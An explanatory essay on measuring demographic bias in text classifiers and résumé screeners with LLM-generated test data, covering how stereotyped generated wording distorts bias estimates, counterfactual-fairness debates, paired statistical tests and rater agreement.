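Exaggeration and flattening need separate measurements, and both require texts written by real members of each group. To check for exaggeration, a tester can measure how much more often a theme appears in one group's texts than in another's, and see whether that gap is larger in the generated texts than in the human ones. To check for flattening, the tester can see whether each group's generated texts vary less than its human ones. Fixing one problem may leave the other in place. Banning the word "resilience" removes a marked word, but the posts may still be just as alike. Making the generator's word choices more random adds some variety, but Zhao and colleagues tried four levels of randomness, and the models' answers were much less varied than people's at every level.

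## How stereotyped wording can create or hide a finding of bias

When a classifier flags more of one group's generated posts than another's, testers usually conclude that it is biased. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The texts differ in the group they signal.
2. Nothing else that could affect the classifier's decision differs.
3. The texts deserve the same label.

If all of these premises are true and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the group must have caused it. Posts written from different demographic profiles don't match one another, so the premises have to hold on average across each group's posts.

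Stereotyped wording breaks the premise that the examples differ only by group. If a generator fills one group's posts with words that real members seldom use, the classifier may be reacting to the group or to those words. The wording can also change a post's correct label. Annotators can catch a changed label, but they have no reason to flag a harmless word that sways the classifier.

To find more changed decisions, an early method by Lohia deliberately swapped other words that strongly influenced the classifier along with the group words. It changed "He is a polite white man" to "She is a rude black woman" and kept the original label. A sentiment classifier that scored the new sentence lower could be reacting to "rude", but the method would count the change as unfairness.

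### A keyword that appears too often

Suppose a classifier flags 10% of harmless posts that lack a certain keyword, whoever wrote them, and the keyword raises that rate by 30 percentage points. The keyword appears in 60% of the posts that a generator writes for one group, in 6% of that group's real posts, and in none of a comparison group's posts.

| | Generated posts | Real posts |
|---|---|---|
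| Group's posts with the keyword | 60% | 6% |
| Increase in the group's flag rate | 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 | 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.018 |
| Group's flag rate | 28% | 11.8% |
| Comparison group's flag rate | 10% | 10% |

The test gives a gap of 0.18 where real posts would give 0.018. On a site that removes flagged posts, a gap of 0.18 means 1,800 extra removals for every 10,000 harmless posts by the group, while a gap of 0.018 means 180. Generating more posts narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the estimate. With 1,000 posts per group, the 95% interval would run from about 0.15 to 0.21, which excludes 0.018.

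With several such words, the gap is roughly

gap = d + Σ kⱼ(gⱼ − cⱼ)

Here kⱼ is how much word j changes the chance of a flag, gⱼ is the share of the group's posts that contain it, and cⱼ is the share of the comparison group's posts that do. The term d is the part of the gap that these words don't explain. The classifier determines k, and the generator determines g and c. The formula is approximate because it assumes that the words' effects add up, but a post with five suspicious words can still be flagged only once.

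The prompt can change g a great deal. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had one model write about Christian and Muslim men and women using four kinds of prompt. Stereotype keywords appeared in more than 5% of the texts for every group when the model continued a story, but for no group when it wrote a personnel memo. They were testing the generator, but the same variation would affect the results of a classifier test that used its texts. If a new prompt cut the keyword's share from 60% to 5%, the gap in the example would fall from 0.18 to 0.015 without any change to the classifier.

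### Penalties that generated posts hide

Flattering words can instead hide bias. Suppose that, among harmless posts without the word "resilience", a classifier flags 10% of the comparison group's and 16% of another group's, a gap of 6 percentage points. Adding the word lowers the chance of a flag by 12 points. If the generator uses it in half of the second group's posts and none of the comparison group's, the measured gap is 6 − 0.50 × 12 = 0 points. If the word appears in only 2% of the second group's real posts and none of the comparison group's, the real gap is 6 − 0.02 × 12, or about 5.8 points. The classifier would pass the test even though it flags the second group's real harmless posts over 50% more often than the comparison group's.

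The generated self-descriptions that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues studied were more positive than people's own for every group, so that tone may affect a hostility classifier's output more than any single word does.

A generator can also hide a penalty by leaving out wording that a group uses. Suppose a dialect spelling raises a classifier's probability of flagging a harmless post by 0.20. If half of a group's real posts contain the spelling and the generator always writes standard English, the test misses a gap of 0.10. A list of marked words wouldn't reveal the omission, because it contains only words that the generator used.

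### Whether a bias exists and how large it is

A defender of the original test could say that a classifier is biased if it penalises a harmless keyword associated with a group, so a test that exposes the penalty has worked. Dixon and colleagues' toxicity classifier gave comments containing the word "gay" toxicity scores that were too high, and it would be odd to dismiss that result because their templates used the word more often than real comments do.

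A well-known definition of fairness supports this objection. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In their example, an insurer charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents than anyone else. The higher price is unfair to members of that race, even though the insurer never looks at race.

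Omitting race from the data doesn't solve the problem. In a simple linear version of the example, a model that uses only the car's colour is unfair, and adding race makes it fair because the model can then correct for the part of the colour preference that comes from race. Similarly, deleting every mention of a group from a set of posts doesn't guarantee that a classifier will treat the group fairly.

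In symbols, a decision is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ with A set to a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ | X = x, A = a)

for every possible decision and every other group a′. A is the person's actual group, X is everything else the classifier can observe, and Ŷ is the decision. To calculate the right-hand side, the tester needs a causal model, which specifies what affects what. The tester uses the known facts to estimate the person's unobserved background, changes the group, and recalculates everything that the group affects, including parts of X. In the insurance example, changing the driver's race may also change the colour of the car.

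For a post, this means comparing what a person wrote with what the same person would have written as a member of another group. Words that really depend on group membership should change too. A test that only swaps a name leaves those words unchanged, so a test that compares whole posts is closer to the definition.

But the definition requires a realistic change. In the keyword example, about 6% of the group's real posts would contain the word. In another 54% of the generated posts, the word comes from the generator's idea of the group, and a real author wouldn't have used it. The objection therefore justifies counting only 0.018 of the gap as an effect of the group. The other 0.162 is an error in the test.

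The result also depends on which causal model the tester assumes. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, defends counterfactual fairness, which he helped to define, but notes that two causal models can fit the same data and experiments yet imply that different classifiers are fair. He adds that equal rates of favourable decisions across groups don't make a classifier counterfactually fair. A tester who finds no gap between two sets of generated posts still doesn't know whether individual authors would have got the same decisions if they had belonged to the other group.

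A test with exaggerated wording can show that a classifier penalises certain words, and that may be enough reason to fix the classifier, but it can't show how much the penalty affects a group in real use. That also depends on how often people use those words.

Confusing the two can lead a company to buy the wrong classifier. Suppose it has to choose between classifier A, which penalises the keyword, and classifier B, which penalises the dialect spelling. The comparison group's examples contain neither.

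| | Rise in chance of a flag | Share of generated posts | Share of real posts | Gap in the test | Gap in real posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A (keyword) | 0.30 | 60% | 6% | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| Classifier B (dialect spelling) | 0.20 | 10% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Classifier B looks much fairer in the test and is much worse for the group in practice.

A small average gap can still be harmful. People who use the keyword face a 0.30 higher chance of a flag each time. If they are the most religious members of the group, the classifier could drive them off the site while hardly changing the group's average. A tester should report both the word's effect on a post that contains it and the share of real posts that contain it.

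### Can a group change on its own?

All of this assumes that a tester can separate a person's group from everything else about them. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that this assumption is mistaken for race. In Kohler-Hausmann's view, race is a system of social meanings that came out of slavery, segregation and other history, unlike a trait such as freckles. It also affects what other facts about a person mean. An employer may interpret the same high school diploma differently for a black applicant and a white one, because segregation left their schools unequal. Likewise, a man and a woman who go to interviews with the same résumé and in identical skirts differ in more than their sex.

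Kohler-Hausmann thinks studies that send out matched applications can provide good evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that applicants with those qualifications deserve equal treatment whatever their race. But she objects to the claim that these studies measure the effect of race alone, since she thinks there is no such effect to measure.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes a similar argument against causal models of fairness. One of its examples is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. The gap disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into. In a causal analysis, an analyst can treat department choice as an effect of sex and hold it fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the link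 between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in our society, so an analyst can't remove the link and assume that sex still means the same thing.

They explain the point with religion. Going to Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of being Catholic in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but it makes little sense to ask what effect Catholicism would have without its beliefs and practices.

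If a fictional Catholic in a bias test mentions Mass, the mention could be part of the group signal or an extra difference that the tester should remove. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, no causal diagram can settle which it is, so the tester has to decide and defend the choice. But even if Mass is part of what it means to be Catholic, a generator that mentions it ten times as often as Catholics do misrepresents how they write.

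Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends causal tests by arguing that they change a signal of race, such as the name on a résumé, and don't need to change anyone's race. He borrows Kohler-Hausmann's example of an imaginary society where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else has to step off the pavement for them. Being a Royal is a social status that can't be reduced to owning a cape, but giving a non-Royal a cape and stick is still a good way to find out whether people treat Royals differently on pavements.

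Weinberger's defence applies only if the tester sets the signal to the value it would have in the real world if the person belonged to the other group. A tester can meet this condition by changing a black applicant's name to one the same applicant might plausibly have had if white. A generated post full of stereotyped wording fails it because few real members of the group would have written such a post.

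He also concedes that the method fails when too many signals depend on the group. After the 2016 US presidential debates, academics staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the real one. This might suggest that being a woman hadn't hurt Clinton, but people may judge the same smile differently on a man, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. Once the tester starts adjusting such details, it is hard to say which to leave alone.

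A generated post is more like that play than like a name on a résumé, because its vocabulary, tone and subject can all mean different things coming from different people. Weinberger's argument therefore supports tests that change one cue in a fixed text better than it supports tests that compare whole invented posts.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) continue the dispute by challenging the common practice of defining the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. Researchers often equate that effect with "disparate treatment", a legal term for treating people differently because of their group, so the definition could help decide discrimination cases in court. Both sides agree that a tester can't choose suitable signals without knowing how the groups live and how other people see them.

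### What models infer from stereotypes

A classifier could penalise a stereotypical word because it has learned to link the word itself to a worse result, or because it uses the word to infer the writer's group and then treats that group worse. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, show that language models infer groups from stereotypical content, even when nothing else in the text suggests them.

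One study used 14,000 conversations built from templates, in which an invented user asked three small open models for advice. The user gave an introduction, which sometimes stated a demographic group, and then made six requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The topics were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup for Asian people.

To find out what a model had inferred, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the user's group from the model's internal state. When users didn't state a race, the probe classed Gemma 2 9B's users as Asian in 7.4% of conversations on neutral topics and 98.8% of those on stereotypically Asian topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from zero to 24.6%.

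These inferences rarely showed up in answers to direct questions such as "What is my race?", where the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of cases. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A tester therefore can't rule out such an inference by asking the classifier whether it inferred the author's group.

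Stereotypes sometimes outweighed a user's stated group. For some combinations, such as white users with interests stereotypical of another race, the probe assigned Gemma's users to the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and to the stated group in 24% to 39%. The probe found that Llama inferred the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. A bias test can therefore count a post towards the group in its author's profile even though the classifier associates the author with a different group.

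These results support the objection that a penalty on stereotypical words can be a penalty on the group. They don't show that it usually is, because the experiments measured what models inferred about users, not how they classified texts. Six stereotypical requests in a row also contain much more stereotyped wording than most real posts would. The probe is also imperfect, since its predictions for Gemma became more random as neutral conversations went on.

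### Finding the cause of a gap

Neplenbroek and colleagues used templates because model-written conversations convey the user's group mostly through the model's own stereotypes, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of those stereotypes. Testing a classifier with generated posts raises the same problem, but a few further checks can narrow down the cause of a gap between groups.

The simplest is to mask the marked words in every group's posts with a neutral placeholder and run the classifier again.

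| Gap before masking | Gap after masking | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0 | The masked words caused the gap |
| 0.18 | 0.18 | Something else in the posts caused it |
| 0 | 0.06 | Flattering words were hiding a penalty |

Placeholders also make a text look strange, and a group with more marked words will have more placeholders in its posts. The tester should therefore mask the same number of ordinary words in another copy of each post, to see how much the placeholders alone affect the results. Annotators should check that masking hasn't changed the correct label.

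If masking words makes the gap disappear, the classifier may still be biased, because the masked words can include ones that real members of the group use and get penalised for. The tester can estimate each word's effect by masking one word at a time, then multiply that effect by the word's frequency in real posts. In the keyword example, this would correct the gap from 0.18 to 0.018.

A tester can also measure how much group information remains in the masked posts by training a separate classifier to predict the author's group from them. This classifier should be tested on fictional people who weren't in its training data, because otherwise it may score well just by recognising individuals. If it predicts well, the posts still contain many group cues, though the classifier under test may not use them. Such cues probably often remain, since Cheng and colleagues' simple classifier could still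 identify groups after they had removed pronouns and explicit group terms.

Poor guesses are harder to interpret, because the guessing classifier may be too weak. A remaining gap between the groups' flag rates can help check this. If the groups are the same size and the gap is 0.18, guessing "group A" for every flagged post and "group B" for every other post would be right 59% of the time, since ½ + 0.18/2 = 0.59. If the guessing classifier does no better than a coin toss on those posts, either it has missed something or the gap is due to chance.

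Guessing the group from real posts is also useful, if the tester has some. If a classifier guessed correctly for 95% of generated posts but 60% of comparable real ones, that would be strong evidence that the generator makes the groups too easy to tell apart.

Neither check separates the classifier's reaction to the author from its reaction to the topic. To separate them, the tester has to use the same briefs for every group, so that each topic appears with each group. The table shows made-up flag rates for harmless posts by Muslim and Christian authors about fasting and bus fares.

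| What the classifier penalises | Muslim author, fasting | Christian author, fasting | Muslim author, bus fares | Christian author, bus fares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The topic | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The author's group | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Only the combination | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A generator that chose its own topics might write mainly about fasting in its examples about Muslims and bus fares in its examples about Christians. The tester would then see only the first and last columns, which differ by 0.20 in every row.

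If the classifier penalises posts about fasting whoever writes them, the harm to Muslims depends on how often they write about it. If 15% of Muslims' real posts and 5% of Christians' were about fasting, a penalty of 0.20 would produce a real gap of 0.20 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.02. If the classifier penalises Muslim authors on both topics, the gap would stay at 0.20 even if everyone wrote about the same things. If it penalises only Muslim authors writing about fasting, the penalty is the easiest to miss, because averaging the two topics halves the gap to 0.10.

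Neplenbroek and colleagues' conversations partly follow this design. They combined stated groups with neutral topics and with topics stereotypical of other groups, but not with topics stereotypical of the stated group. A bias test also needs that last combination, because a generator is most likely to produce it.

Crossing topics with groups doesn't guarantee that the topics are the same for each group. A generator asked for a post about fasting may write about Ramadan for the Muslim author and Lent for the Christian one, and the classifier may react to those words. A post about bus fares has to signal the author's group somehow, and mentioning religion in a complaint about fares may look odd enough to affect the classifier's decision. Both problems are easier to avoid in a résumé, where a tester can write the qualifications and then add the identity.

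## Keeping qualifications equal in synthetic résumés

A language model asked to write a résumé may invent a different career depending on the applicant's name. *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found this in résumés written by GPT-3.5. The researchers chose 32 names, four for each combination of two genders and four racial groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and white), and requested ten résumés per name. The prompt gave the name, said that the person was applying for a position in the United States, and asked for education, skills and up to three jobs. The researchers then coded all 320 résumés by hand.

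Women's résumés had about 16 fewer months of work experience than men's, and Asian names also came with less experience, by about 18 months. Most of these fictional applicants had worked for only a few years, so both differences are large. The evidence for them is moderate, with p-values of about 0.02 and 0.01 among several other comparisons. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real one.)

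The immigrant markers are clearer. Armstrong and colleagues chose names unlikely to suggest an immigrant, but 65% of the résumés for Hispanic names listed Spanish, and 45% of those for Asian names mentioned languages, usually Asian ones. Fifteen of the 80 Asian résumés listed education and work in Asia, and a few of the Hispanic ones listed both in Mexico. None of the white or Black résumés mentioned study or work abroad.

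Synthetic résumés make a misleading bias test if qualifications differ between groups. Suppose a classifier shortlists everyone with at least two years of experience, and 70% of the men's résumés but only 50% of the women's meet that requirement. The demographic parity difference would be 0.20 even though the classifier ignores sex, because the whole gap would come from the way the language model wrote the résumés.

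In a separate experiment, Armstrong and colleagues put the same names on ten fixed résumés and had GPT-3.5 score them. With one of three prompts, résumés with white names scored about one point higher out of 100 than the others. With the other two, race had no significant effect. So GPT-3.5 scored identical résumés almost equally, even though the résumés it wrote for these names were quite different.

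A model can give men and women different qualifications even when the prompt specifies the occupation. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. Within the same occupation, women were on average 1.6 years younger than men and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. US census data show no clear age difference between men and women in the workforce, so the age gap in the résumés doesn't reflect a real one.

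The same model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100 and gave older applicants higher scores, especially older men. With occupation and name held constant, each year of age added about 0.04 points, so an age gap of 1.6 years would change the average score by only about 0.06. But under a strict requirement, such as five years of experience, the same gap could noticeably affect who makes the shortlist.

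### Drawing the attributes first

One remedy is to keep the language model from choosing the qualifications. The tool by Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues draws a person's attributes before a language model writes any prose, so a tester could use it to draw the degree, skills and years of experience independently of sex and ethnicity.

Drawing each résumé's qualifications independently makes the groups equal only on average. If experience has a standard deviation of four years and each group has 50 résumés, the groups' averages will typically differ by about 0.8 years by chance. With 180,000 résumés per group, the difference would be about five days. The VoxDev article *AI in hiring* describes an experiment on that scale, in which researchers randomly assigned experience, education and skills to about 361,000 fictitious résumés. They found that five models tended to favour women and disadvantage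 Black men.

A tester with fewer résumés can use each set of qualifications once for every group, so that all groups have identical qualifications. The generator may still describe the groups in different words. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues tried their tool on 1,000 fictional people and counted the adjectives in the resulting descriptions. "Resilient" appeared 110 times for women and 45 times for men, and "dynamic" 297 times for women and 151 times for men. They call the differences marginal because each word is a small share of all the adjectives. The difference could still matter if a classifier scores applicants higher for being "dynamic".

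*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) found that such differences can be enough to identify an applicant's gender in German résumés. The researchers combined each of 30 anonymous questionnaires from real job seekers with 40 names, half German and half Turkish, and had several language models turn each combination into a résumé. The researchers then removed the names, replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, and trained a simple classifier to guess the gender of the name from the remaining words.

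If this classifier compared one man's résumé with one woman's, it would correctly identify the man's about 90% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 92% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Guessing would give 50%. Résumés with German and Turkish names were much harder to tell apart, with results between 50% and 58% for every model.

Most of the gender signal came from a few word choices. The models tended to describe women with "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist. For men, GPT-4o-mini often used the gendered "Fachmann", and Gemini tended to use "Profi". German grammar probably explains part of this, so the signal may be weaker in English. Leininger and colleagues point out that being able to infer gender from a résumé isn't evidence of discrimination. But if a screening classifier scored "Fachmann" higher than "Fachkraft", a test with these résumés would show a gender gap between people with the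 same qualifications.

### Writing the résumé before the identity

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) splits the writing into two stages, because the generator can't adapt a résumé to a name it hasn't seen yet. The authors haven't published the code or the résumés. Six of the seven work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company with a commercial interest in methods for auditing hiring software.

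A language model first writes base résumés for a job, leaving out name, age, nationality, religion and disability. It then writes variants of each résumé that add a demographic signal and are supposed to keep the same skills and experience. If this works as intended, any change in a candidate's score comes from the added signal.

The base candidates deliberately include both qualified and unqualified people, because a test with only qualified candidates would miss a classifier that promotes unqualified people from a favoured group.

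Borderline candidates are also useful, because excellent applicants may all score near the maximum regardless of their group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) avoids this by giving each fictional applicant three weaknesses: too few years of experience, one missing skill, and a most recent job in a different industry.

Yashwant and colleagues advise using different model families to write and score the résumés. This matters less in a paired design, which compares two versions of the same résumé, because if a model scores its own style higher by a constant amount, the effect would cancel out. It becomes a problem if one version contains more of the model's writing, for example an added paragraph about a disability. Using two families reduces this risk, but both may have learned the same stereotypes. Guilbeault and colleagues used one model to write and score, so their results could partly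 reflect higher scores for the model's own style.

### Paired tests and many comparisons

When every résumé exists in two versions, the tester should compare the two versions of each résumé. For example, a classifier might see 200 résumés, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's.

| | Shortlisted with woman's name | Rejected with woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted with man's name | 120 | 15 |
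| Rejected with man's name | 5 | 60 |

The classifier shortlists 67.5% of the men and 62.5% of the women. A test that treats them as two unrelated groups of 200 gives a p-value of about 0.3, so by that test the gap could easily be chance. McNemar's test uses only the 20 résumés whose decision changed with the name, because the 180 that got the same decision twice give no information about the name's effect. If the name didn't matter, each of the 20 would be equally likely to favour the man or the woman, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed 15 to 5 would be about 0.04.

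Pairing makes very small effects detectable. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of yes decisions was only 1.92 percentage points higher for men than for women. When the two decisions in a pair differed, the man got the yes 1,750 times and the woman 827 times, a split far too uneven to be chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one of 13 models that significantly favoured men.

When a classifier gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, testers can use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the score changes within pairs by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases.

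Running many tests makes false positives more likely. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compares ten groups of names with one another, which gives 45 comparisons for each version of a résumé. With a cutoff of 0.05, about two of these would look significant by chance even if the classifier treated every group the same.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one its own cutoff, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. The tester then finds the largest p-value that meets its cutoff, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. Suppose the 200 résumés were part of an audit with ten comparisons, six of which had p-values above 0.05. These are the other four:

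| Rank | p-value | Cutoff | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.020 | No |

The gap between men and women (p = 0.041) would no longer count as a finding. A tester who reported only that one of the ten comparisons would give a false impression of the evidence.

### What the two-stage audit could detect

Yashwant and colleagues demonstrated their method with 5 jobs, 100 base candidates and 10 treatments (the neutral résumé and nine variants). The classifier they tested scores how similar a résumé is to a job description and ranks the candidates by that score. They evaluated each treatment on nine measures. Of the 90 evaluations, 86 passed and four were borderline.

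The neutral résumés themselves had a borderline score on nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when qualified candidates are closer to the top of the list. They scored 0.786, just under the pass mark of 0.80. Demographic signals can't have caused this, because nobody had added any yet, so the classifier's ranking was imperfect to begin with. Two variants were also borderline, at 0.793 and 0.780, but compared with the neutral score, neither looks like evidence of bias. If an audit had reported only the variants, readers could easily have mistaken a mediocre ranking for discrimination.

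The clean results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers ranked each variant only against other candidates with the same variant. If the classifier took 0.10 off the score of every North African woman, a list of only North African women would keep the same order, and the same ten people would make the shortlist. Eight of the nine measures depend on these rankings, so they would not detect the penalty.

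McNemar's test couldn't have detected a difference either, because every shortlist has ten places and so the number of candidates who drop out always equals the number who replace them. A better design would rank each variant against the neutral versions of the other 99 candidates. A penalised candidate would then lose places to people without the penalty, as in a real applicant pool.

The remaining measure, the average change in score, is somewhat reassuring. All nine variants scored slightly higher than the neutral résumés, by 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the largest increase, for an older woman with a disability, was statistically significant after correction. Since even the smallest changes were positive, the added text may have made the résumés slightly more similar to the job descriptions. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length to the base résumés would test this.

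It's also unclear which characteristic caused that increase. The method calls for one demographic signal at a time, but every variant in the demonstration changes at least two of the five characteristics, and most change three or four. The paper also classifies its neutral résumé as that of a young man with a French name who lives nearby and has no disability, so the variants are compared with that profile rather than with a person of unknown identity.

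### Modelling CVs on donated ones

Saldivar and colleagues built synthetic CVs from 948 of 1,211 donated CVs, rather than having a language model invent careers. The tester chooses a job sector, the years of experience and a demographic attribute. A program then finds donated CVs that fit, estimates how many entries such a CV usually has, and combines entries from different donors. A research assistant rated how coherent each result was, and 1,730 of the 2,218 synthetic CVs passed. They contain education, jobs and skills, but no names or photographs.

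The synthetic CVs look realistic. Three hundred crowd workers each saw five real and five synthetic CVs, and identified them correctly 53% of the time. The paper also reports that they recognised 52% of the real CVs and mistook 55% of the synthetic ones for real, which would imply an accuracy slightly below 50%, but both accuracy figures are close to chance.

Making synthetic résumés realistic doesn't make the groups equally qualified, and can even make them less so. The tester can hold the sector and years of experience constant, but the degrees, job titles and skills follow those of the people who donated their CVs. If the women who donated CVs had more junior titles than the men, the synthetic women will tend to have them too. A gap between the groups in the classifier's results could then come from bias in the classifier or from differences in the careers described.

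The collection also leaves out many of the people a tester may want to study. To protect donors, the program needs at least 20 real CVs for any combination of characteristics. As a result, no synthetic CV combines two demographic attributes, and none represents a disabled person or a member of a non-Christian religion. The coherence check excluded people with unusual careers, such as a web design and marketing graduate who works as a motorcycle mechanic, so it could have removed people whose qualifications employers don't recognise, including some migrants.

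These CVs would probably be more useful as base résumés for a two-stage test. The tester could put each one under names from every group, which would make the qualifications identical across groups. This would take little extra work because the CVs come without names.

### Cues that change the qualifications

Adding an identity to a finished résumé can still change how qualified the person looks. Yashwant and colleagues allow years of experience as a signal of age, so the older version of a candidate may also have more experience. To check that the qualifications haven't changed, they propose comparing the classifier's scores for the neutral résumé and the variant. But they also use the difference between those scores to measure bias, so they can't tell whether the résumé or the classifier caused it. A better check would be to have someone list the skills, job titles and dates in both versions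 and compare the lists. Better still, software could insert a fixed sentence and leave the rest of the résumé unchanged.

A fixed sentence can also make an applicant look more qualified. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* signals groups partly through extra entries relevant to the applicant's profession. Leading an association of Black engineers, for example, suggests both race and leadership. Every group would need an equally impressive entry, and people may disagree about which entries are equally impressive.

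Disability is harder because the signal may include time away from work. If a generator adds a two-year medical leave to a résumé with eight years of continuous work, the applicant has lost a quarter of their experience. The tester can separate the two effects by writing all four combinations. These scores are made up:

| | No break | Two-year break |
|---|---|---|
| No disability mentioned | 80 | 72 |
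| Disability mentioned | 78 | 70 |

A tester who compared the original résumé only with the version that adds both a career break and a mention of a disability would find a ten-point penalty and attribute it to disability. The full table shows that eight of those points come from the break and two from the mention of a disability. The eight-point penalty still affects disabled people who have had to stop working for a while, but it also affects parents who took time off, and telling the classifier to ignore disability wouldn't remove it.

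## What human judges can and cannot confirm

Most of the methods so far rely at some point on a person reading the texts. Someone has to confirm that masking a word hasn't changed a post's label, or that a résumé with an added identity still lists the same skills. The meaning of a high rating depends on what the tester asked people to judge.

| Question | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|
| Is the text fluent? | It may have the wrong label or signal no group |
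| Can you tell which group it signals? | It may be a caricature |
| Is the label right? | It may be something nobody would write |
| Could a person have written it? | That person may be nothing like the one in the profile |
| Is it free of stereotyped wording? | It may not signal the group at all |

Fryer and colleagues kept most of these questions apart when they had people rate rewritten comments. Many other checks cover only one or two.

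### Convincing texts with the wrong label

*ToxiGen* (2022), an early collection of 274,000 statements that GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups, shows that generated text can pass for human writing without matching the label its prompt intended. For 90.5% of the statements they saw, most raters thought a person had written them. But in a smaller comparison, when the prompt called for a toxic statement, raters agreed that the result was toxic only 67.7% of the time. With a technique that steered the text towards fooling a toxicity classifier, the figure fell to 40.3%. A tester who copied the labels from the prompts would count many of a classifier's correct decisions as missed toxicity.

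The 90.5% figure is also hard to interpret because the model wrote all the statements. A rater who answered "human" every time would have produced a score of 100%.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested PersonaHate, their collection of generated statements by fictional speakers. Three annotators judged these statements mixed with real social media posts. They thought humans had written 59.0% of the generated texts and 77.5% of the real ones, and they were right 59.2% of the time overall, where guessing would give 50%. They rated the generated texts as slightly less natural, at 4.06 out of 5 against 4.47. The generated texts were short monologues and the real ones were posts, so the format may have helped annotators identify some of the generated texts.

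People find it hard to tell these texts from human writing, as they did with the synthetic CVs, which they identified correctly 53% of the time. But this only shows that a person could have written them. To test for bias, researchers also need to know whether members of a particular group write like that.

### Authentic or merely familiar

A judge deciding whether a post sounds like a Catholic's will compare it with their own idea of how Catholics write. If that idea is a stereotype that the generator has also learned, the post will seem authentic because it is stereotyped. A real Catholic's complaint about bus fares may seem less convincing than a generated post about Mass. People's predictions in the inkblot study showed that they exaggerate group differences.

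Judges may call generated posts authentic because the posts match familiar stereotypes. A tester can check for this by mixing in real posts by members of the group. If judges call 80% of the generated posts authentic but only 55% of the real ones, that would suggest they are rewarding stereotypes.

Judges also need to see the generated texts themselves. In PersonaHate, GPT-4o inferred descriptions of speakers, called personas, from posts on the forum 4chan. Annotators judged these personas against the original posts, flagging only 3.2% as stereotypical and giving them an average of 4.20 out of 5 for fidelity. They didn't check for stereotypes in the statements that models then wrote in those speakers' voices. A model given a faithful description of an angry retired soldier can still mention the army in every post.

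A judge who reads the posts one at a time would miss this, as well as the overused "abuela". It would be better to show the judge twenty posts by different fictional members of a group, next to twenty real ones, and ask which themes come up too often.

### How much two judges agree

The percentage of texts on which two raters agree can be misleading, because they would agree on some texts by chance. If each rater calls 30 of 100 texts stereotyped and they agree on 80 texts, that 80% includes the agreement expected by chance.

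| | Rater B: stereotyped | Rater B: not stereotyped |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: stereotyped | 20 | 10 |
| Rater A: not stereotyped | 10 | 60 |

If both had picked their 30 texts at random, they would both say "stereotyped" for about 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the texts and both say "not stereotyped" for about 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

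κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate. Here, the raters agreed on only 20 of the 40 texts that at least one of them called stereotyped.

The same 80% agreement means much less when stereotyped texts are rare. If each rater flagged only 10 of the 100 texts and they still agreed on 80, they would never have flagged the same text. Chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be −0.11.

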